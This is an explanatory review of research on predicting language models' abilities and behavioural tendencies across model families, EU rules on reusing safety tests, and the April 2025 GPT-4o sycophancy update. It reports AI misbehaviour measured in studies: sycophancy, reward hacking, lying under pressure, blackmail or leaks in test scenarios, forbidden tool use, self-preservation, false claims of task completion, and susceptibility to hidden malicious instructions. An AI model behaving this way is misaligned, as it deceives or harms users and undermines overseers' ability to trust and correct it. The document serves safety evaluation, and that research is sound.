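Ruan and colleagues fitted the method to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The target tasks included word unscrambling and questions in Persian, which other researchers had described as "emergent" because performance seemed to jump at a certain size. Ability scores predicted performance much more accurately than compute did. For two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues made prediction harder by using only the weakest models and leaving out a mathematics test that overlapped with the targets.

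They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, before many of the test models had come out. By September they had results for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions still held up well. This is stronger evidence than the original split, because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit unreleased models.

Using only weaker chat models, the method also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require many steps and tool use. But each of these tests had only one or two held-out models, so this result could be partly luck.

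A small set of models can be enough if the families differ. Ruan and colleagues searched for the combination of families that should give the lowest prediction error. Twelve models from Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and DeepSeek-Coder (a family specialised in programming) reproduced the main trends from all 47 models. The families that improved the predictions were those that covered a wide range of abilities.

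### Later tests on more models

Kearns (2026) ran a larger test in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 reasoning tasks. Kearns predicted scores on each task from scores on the other 18. The method of Ruan and colleagues predicted all 19 tasks better than parameter count alone did, with an average squared error of 1.47 on the test data compared with 3.56. Kearns's own method, which handles size separately and allows for measurement error, reduced the error to 1.16, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

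Kearns objects that the first component is largely a proxy for size. In one typical fit, size explained about 53% of its variation. But the component predicts the missing tasks much better than size does, so it must contain other useful information.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, used 285 models from 170 families. They argue that Ruan and colleagues' approach fits and predicts poorly because it has too many separate coefficients for families and tests. Their version gives each family its own starting level on four skills but uses the same slopes for all families, as Maia Polo and colleagues had done. They withheld ten models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, but kept smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the 95% prediction intervals contained the real scores.

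Of the four skills, following precise instructions is the closest to a tendency. It depended much less on model size than common-sense reasoning did: its coefficient on the logarithm of parameter count was 0.19, compared with 0.84 for common-sense reasoning. The chat versions of Yi 1.5 were clearly better than the base versions at following precise instructions, but differed little from them in the other skills. Cai and colleagues count a chat model and its base model as separate families because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict from one family to another.

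General ability also explains most of the variation in newer sets of models. It accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and 79.4% across recent leading models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Some of the remaining variation is related to who developed the model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cites an analysis in which the second component was "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding and weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

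Results are less consistent for methods that start from pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that scores on other tasks closely followed a simple law in only 39% of cases, and that minor changes to the set-up could completely change the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a more flexible method, a neural network that learns from other models' progress during their training. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve, and it worked on model families absent from its training data. But it needs early scores from the model it is predicting, just as Ruan and colleagues' method needs that model's scores on ordinary tests.

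### The same score with opposite behaviour

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), an early study of 35 models, showed why ability scores may not be enough to predict tendencies. It tested the models on seven experiments from psychology and measured both how well they performed and how they approached the tasks. Its multilevel regression grouped fine-tuned models with the model they came from, so that several versions of Llama 2 would not count as independent evidence.

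In one experiment, a model earns more each time it inflates an imaginary balloon but loses everything if the balloon bursts. Llama 2 70B and its chat version earned the same score, although one never took a risk and the other always risked everything. A method that used only their scores would have treated them as the same.

### Planning ability and avoiding danger

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, measured an ability and a tendency on the same tasks. They asked models to plan a robot's actions in situations with a hidden danger. For example, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a drawer is safe. The model is told about the child but not which actions are dangerous.

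A plan is feasible if it achieves the goal. Safety intention is the share of tasks on which the model avoids the danger, whether or not its plan would work. Across 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but safety intention ranged only from 37.6% to 56.9%. In the fitted trends, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 26.8 points in feasibility and 4.5 points in safety intention.

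These slopes pool several families, which can hide the trend within each one, but Meta's models alone show a similar pattern. From Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 405B, feasibility rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and safety intention from 41.4% to 52.0%, or about 24 and 5 points per tenfold increase in model size.

Larger models can still look much safer if a test counts only plans that are both feasible and safe. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of such plans is close to the product of feasibility and safety intention. For the two Llama models, this product rises from 0.2% to 27.3%. It would have reached 21.7% even if safety intention had stayed at 41.4%, so most of the apparent gain in safety comes from better planning.

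Larger models may improve at recognising danger more than the small rise in safety intention suggests. A model that can barely plan might avoid some dangers by accident, for instance by leaving out the step where it puts the knife down. If so, the smallest models' scores partly reflect incompetence. The same may be true of small models' apparent resistance to sycophancy.

The trend in the open models did not predict the scores of all the proprietary models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had safety intentions of 50.3% and 54.5%, within the open models' range. GPT-5 with its highest reasoning setting reached 81.4%, and two Gemini models that also reason before answering scored 71.6% and 73.7%. The open models' trend was 4.5 points per tenfold increase in size, so an open model at 56.9% would need more than five further tenfold increases to match GPT-5. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap,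 since open reasoning models stayed below 57%. Zhang and colleagues suspect a combination of reasoning and proprietary training, but they could not examine that training.

### Whether safer behaviour comes with ability

Other studies disagree about how closely tendencies follow ability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports the clearest evidence for a link. Across 37 behaviours and 24 models, a single component explained 60.2% of the variation, so a model that behaved well in one respect usually behaved well in others. Among the 19 models with a general capability score, this component correlated with that score at 0.72. Self-preservation was an exception, and tended to be weaker in models that behaved well overall.

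In contrast, *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and avoiding harmful tools under pressure. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores answers for physical and social harm, found little connection between capability and safety within two developers' models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety. Two similar steps between Gemini models raised capability by about 0.6 and safety by at most 0.11.

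The choice of models may explain some of the disagreement. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), more capable models were less misaligned in an original set of 21, with a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment. This pattern did not hold in 19 new models, where the correlation was +0.07. Across all 40 models it was −0.16, and within individual organisations the correlations varied in sign and averaged −0.14. A model's developer was more informative than its capability. After adjustment for capability, the effect size for differences between organisations was 0.34 for misalignment and 0.57 for resisting jailbreaks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

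Relationships between tendencies may transfer better than the strength of each tendency. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) used prompts and training to push three models towards various traits, then looked at which other traits changed too. The same three clusters of traits appeared in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the 95th percentile of random data. However, two of the models were the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B, so the evidence is less independent than it would be from three unrelated models.

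### The average of the other models

Another way to predict a tendency is to ignore ability and average what other models do in the same situation. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tried this on nine evaluations. Their 12 entries came from six labs and included three leading models, each entered twice, with and without reasoning. When they predicted one version of a model, they left the other version out of the average.

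In their sycophancy test, each situation is an exam subject, and the rate is how often a model gives up a correct answer after the user objects. To predict GPT-5.5's rates, they averaged the other models' rates in each subject and correlated these averages with GPT-5.5's own. The table shows the mean correlation across models.

| Behaviour | Situations compared | Number per model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
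| Reward hacking: choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | Exam subjects | 23 | 0.89 |
| Capability: answering correctly | Exam subjects | 23 | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure | Topics and styles of prompt | 9 | 0.73 |
| Sycophancy | Exam subjects | 23 | 0.67 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | Task scenarios | 10 | 0.46 |
| Passing an airline customer to a human | Customer requests | 7 | 0.38 |
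| Demographic discrimination | Types of decision and applicant | 33 | 0.31 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | Versions of three scenarios | 24 | 0.30 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | Customer requests | 7 | −0.09 |

The high correlations for reward hacking and sycophancy partly reflect ability. Both tests use the same exam subjects as the capability test, and models may be easier to tempt or talk out of an answer in subjects they find hard. If they all struggle with the same subjects, they will appear to share the tendency. The correlation for lying under pressure is better evidence that a tendency can follow a common pattern across models. Blandfort and Pawar used only statements that the model agreed with when asked neutrally, then measured how often it contradicted them under pressure. But that correlation comes from just nine situations per model.

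The result for airline policy is even less certain. With seven situations, a single model's correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. On a separate set of situations that Blandfort and Pawar used for development, the mean correlation was +0.32. The −0.09 shows only that the average didn't help with prediction in these seven situations, not that models disagree about when to break the rules.

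### How much is specific to one model

A low correlation can mean that models behave differently or that the measurements are noisy. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, c, which is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the random error in a model's measured rates. If r is the correlation with the average of the other models, the model-specific share is

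1 − (r/c)²

The square of r is the share of the measured variation that the average explains, and the square of c is the share that isn't noise. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the real variation that the model has in common with the others, and the rest is specific to the model. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the common share is 0.36/0.81, or 44%, and the model-specific share is 56%.

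The model-specific share ranged from about 0.04 for capability to about 0.97 for airline policy. It was 0.76 for discrimination, 0.62 for using forbidden tools and about 0.10 for reward hacking. Reward hacking has a larger model-specific share than capability even though its correlation is higher, probably because Blandfort and Pawar used 60 questions per subject for reward hacking and only 20 for capability, so noise accounts for more of the disagreement on capability.

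These shares also depend on which models are in the pool, as Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge. Even the number of models matters. Suppose there is no noise and every pair of models has a correlation of ρ. The correlation between one model and the average of n others is then

r = ρ√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the model-specific share is 75% with one other model in the pool and about 55% with ten, and it approaches 50% as the pool grows. The share falls even though the model's behaviour stays the same, because a larger pool gives a better estimate of what the models have in common. Related models would lower the share further. Refusal patterns are nearly identical within a pretraining run, which suggests that a pool of chat models built on one base model could make almost any behaviour look universal. A share of 0.10 for reward hacking is therefore specific to this pool and this test,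 and another pool could give a different figure.

### Agreement about situations but not about level

These correlations, like those between refusal patterns, show whether models agree on which situations are worse, not how often each model misbehaves. Blandfort and Pawar separately report the error in predicting that rate. The mean rate of the other models differed from a model's real rate by 18 percentage points on average. Overestimates and underestimates were about equally common and equally large, so the overall bias was −1 point. An 18-point error is large for a safety test, because a developer might release a model that misbehaves 2% of the time but not one that misbehaves 20% of the time.

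Even that figure leaves out some of the most important differences between models. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed anyone, leaked information or let anyone die in any of the 24 versions of the scenarios, while some other models did. A correlation is undefined when a model's rate is always zero, so Blandfort and Pawar excluded these cases from both the correlations and the error in level. Predicting the rate of a model that never misbehaves by averaging over models that sometimes do will always give too high a number.

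The average is still useful for deciding what to test. If most models lie more under one kind of pressure, a developer with a new model should test that kind of pressure first. The developer then has to run the test to find out how often the new model lies.

### When the conditions matter more than the family

Predictions can also fail because people use the same model in different ways. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models from seven families on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. In some conditions the models had only the question, while in others they also had search results or an explanation written by a clinician. The study measured accuracy, high-risk errors (those that could seriously harm a patient) and dangerous overconfidence (consistently choosing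 a risky wrong answer when asked repeatedly).

| Source of variation | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of use | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| Model family | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| Combination of family and condition | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Everything else, including size within a family | 42% | 43% | 37% |

The conditions explained far more than the family did, but accuracy shows almost the same split, so this doesn't separate tendencies from abilities. High-risk errors are also wrong answers by definition, so they should become rarer as accuracy improves. The choice of model can still matter despite the low figures for family, because the models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and differences between large and small models of the same family fall in the last row.

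The shares also depend on how different the conditions were. Clinicians who knew the correct answer wrote the explanations, which raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. Without such strong help, the conditions would probably have explained less. Wind and colleagues call their analysis descriptive because the models differ in many ways at once.

A more realistic change had inconsistent effects. When models received a report from a system that searched a radiology website in several steps, their average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.1%. Their average rate of dangerous overconfidence stayed at 8.0%, but the rate fell in 14 of the 34 models and rose in 18. A hospital that tested the search system with one model would therefore have had little idea whether it would make another model safer or more dangerous.

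## When developers and rules let one model's results stand for another

Developers now release new versions of their chat models every few weeks, and they don't repeat every safety test on each one. They take some of the evidence for a new model from an earlier or larger one that they consider similar. European rules allow this under conditions that suit abilities better than tendencies. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o showed how much a tendency can change between two versions of one model even when most of the developer's tests look good.

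### What the EU code lets a developer skip

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

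That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. The developer identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The assessment must cover four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

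A developer can do less if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. The comparison applies to one risk at a time.

| Duty | What changes for a similarly safe model |
|---|---|
| Have independent experts test the model before release | The developer may skip this for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | The developer may skip this for that risk |
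| Update the report on a leading model every six months | The developer may skip this if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report | The developer may skip this |

The developer must still identify the risks, run benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. More generally, the Code does not require developers to duplicate earlier assessments that are still appropriate. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explains the purpose using Anthropic's three model sizes. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, most of the work goes into Opus.

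A reference model must normally have passed the full assessment itself, but a model that was on the market before the chapter came out can qualify without it. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Under the Code, developers are assumed to know their own models well. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or do the assessment work it skipped.

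The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially. The examples are architecture, capabilities, propensities (the Code's word for tendencies), affordances such as access to tools, and safety mitigations.

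In these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so an assessment of one version of GPT-4o would not automatically cover the next version under the same name.

### Equal scores and equal tendencies

The benchmark condition makes sense for abilities. If a new model knows no more about making weapons than an acceptable reference model, it probably can't give much more help with making them. A smaller model in the same family also meets the first condition easily, because it will rarely make a new kind of attack possible.

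A lower score on ability tests offers no such reassurance about tendencies, because weaker models sometimes behave worse, as the smaller Llama 3 models did when users suggested wrong answers. Models with equal scores can also have different tendencies. The two Llama 2 models in the balloon experiment earned the same score with opposite attitudes to risk. Lu and colleagues found that even versions that refuse equally often can diverge in the next stage of training.

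A developer could include benchmarks of tendencies, and the Code's wording leaves room for that. It would then have to reverse the condition for tests on which a high score is good, such as refusing harmful requests. It would also need enough prompts to justify the word "negligible". Suppose two versions each fail on a share p of n prompts, and their results on the same prompts correlate at r. The 95% margin of error for the difference is

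1.96·√(2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n)

If two versions of a model each fail on about 20% of 500 prompts and their results are uncorrelated, the margin of error on the difference between their failure rates is 5 percentage points, so a real rise of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 3,100 prompts for each version, or about 600 if the results had a correlation of 0.8. Related versions often fail on the same prompts, so giving both the same test can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed.

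The third condition explicitly mentions propensities, but it covers only *known* differences. If a developer has never measured sycophancy in either version, it doesn't know whether they differ in that respect, so it has no known difference to report. Comparing architectures is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, since two chat models built on one base model can fail on quite different jailbreaks after different safety training. Even repeating a training recipe exactly can change the results, because training involves chance. The condition's examples don't include post-training data or rewards, although Samwald and colleagues elsewhere name further post-training as a change that may require an updated report.

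### How developers reuse results

In its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind relied on its tests of Gemini 3 Pro for dangerous capabilities, because Flash was less capable than Pro and Pro had not reached any critical level.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports no meaningful new capabilities in the domains covered by Google's safety framework, and concludes from the results for Gemini 3.7 Flash that the new model is also unlikely to reach a critical level. The card doesn't mention the EU clause, but its reasoning is similar.

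According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the reference model had reached the alert threshold, an early warning set below the critical level, for both weapons and cyberattacks. Some experts got accurate, actionable information from it for every step of two weapons scenarios. Google also advertised the successor as better at software engineering, which is useful in cyberattacks. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on Google's finding that performance in the dangerous domains had not materially increased, but the card gives no scores for that comparison.

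Google did retest ordinary safety behaviour. Violations of its content policies fell by 0.4 percentage points in the main text test but rose by 5.4 points in the multilingual one. Reusing the earlier multilingual result would have hidden this rise. Google DeepMind called the rise a slight regression and wrote that a manual review had found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. The two earlier model cards contain the same sentence, so it provides little information about this change.

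Anthropic separated capability from behaviour more explicitly in May 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 placed the model's capabilities for autonomous work between those of two models the company had already assessed, Opus 4.7 and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic relied partly on the Mythos Preview assessment to conclude that Opus 4.8 did not raise the risk from misalignment, but it also ran a new alignment assessment and considered extra risks from releasing the model to the general public.

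The new tests were worth running because they showed a weakness that could not be inferred from Opus 4.8 being more capable than Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 improved on most measures of alignment, but it was less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acted as an agent, for example against malicious instructions hidden in the material it was reading. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed that gap in practice.

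Even results for a single trait, such as honesty, may not all carry over to a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was more willing to assert things it knew to be false when instructed to in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Relying on a general summary of its predecessors' honesty would have overestimated the new model's honesty under such instructions and underestimated its honesty about finishing tasks.

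Developers also reuse results between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. *Scope of testing*, part of OpenAI's system card for its reasoning model o1, says that results from a near-final checkpoint still applied to later releases, because the base model was the same and later post-training had brought only incremental improvements in following instructions and formats. This argument is reasonable for tests of dangerous knowledge, which a little training on formatting is unlikely to add. It is weaker for tests of behavioural tendencies, because even ordinary preference data can change them considerably.

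### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times before it released another version in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version kept the name GPT-4o but was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what changed in the update. During post-training, the company uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been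 limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the positive results and the testers' impressions, and it released the model.

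The user trial was poorly suited to detecting this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If people sometimes rate an answer higher for agreeing with them, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable and also improves its trial results. An independent check would have to measure agreement directly, for example by asking the model the same question with and without the user's opinion.

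By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised that there was a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch.

The incident is good evidence that models can share a name and lineage and still behave differently. A sycophancy score for the previous version, had one existed, would have been misleading for the new one. The incident also shows that a developer can substantially change a tendency without intending to, so it is risky to rely on what the developer "reasonably foresees".

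OpenAI did run new tests on the new version, so this was not strictly a failure of reuse. But none of the tests measured sycophancy, and repeating the full set would have produced the same reassuring results. One incident also can't show how often updates go wrong. This one became public because the change was large enough for people to notice, while smaller changes in other updates may have gone undetected. OpenAI did not publish sycophancy rates for the two versions or an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the size of the effect and the contribution of the new reward remain uncertain.

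The EU clause might not have prevented the release even if it had existed then. Sycophancy is not one of the four compulsory risks, although a developer could count it under risks to mental health. The standard benchmark results looked good. The testers' doubts might have counted as "other reasonable grounds" for concern, but only if OpenAI had given them more weight.

### When reuse is reasonable, and how to check it

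There are strong practical reasons to reuse test results from one model for another. Samwald and colleagues suggest that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most tests of systemic risk. Google published the cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash in consecutive months, so one full round of testing could take most of the time between releases. Many updates are minor, and experts who repeat a weapons test on a slightly changed model have less time to examine a substantially new one. A rule that required the same testing for every update might also discourage developers from releasing safety fixes quickly.

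For dangerous abilities, a developer can reasonably reuse a full assessment if the new model is no more capable in the relevant domain, has no new tools and has no weaker safeguards. The developer should compare the new model with the last fully assessed model. If each release were instead compared with the one before and allowed to be 2 points worse, the tenth could be 20 points worse than the assessed model without any release failing its comparison. The Code seems to prevent such chains by requiring that the reference model itself has had a full assessment, with an exception for older models.

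Developers need to retest a model's tendencies whenever its post-training changes, but the test can be short. The 19-point rise in OLMo 3's sycophancy during DPO would have been clear from just 200 questions per version, at almost five standard errors. The Code already calls for developers to run lighter tests at chosen trigger points during a model's development. A new reward signal or preference dataset would be a sensible trigger.

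When comparing two versions of a model, developers should test both again rather than copy the old score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones originally launched. OpenAI's policies, graders and test questions also change over time, which makes scores from different system cards hard to compare.

The same card describes two checks that a developer could reuse on each new version. The first is to repeat jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds of testing. This can show whether an old weakness has returned, but it favours the new model because attackers found those prompts by trying them on its predecessors. OpenAI therefore also used attacks from a system that had not supplied any of the training examples. For the second check, OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its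 coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A replay like this can catch misbehaviour in situations that nobody thought to write a test for, but only if the monitor recognises it.

A gradual release can catch some of the remaining problems. OpenAI recognised the problem with GPT-4o within a few days of widespread use, and it has since planned an optional early trial for some updates. But OpenAI had also released the April update to a small group first. Another trial would help only if OpenAI examined what the model told people as well as whether they liked it.
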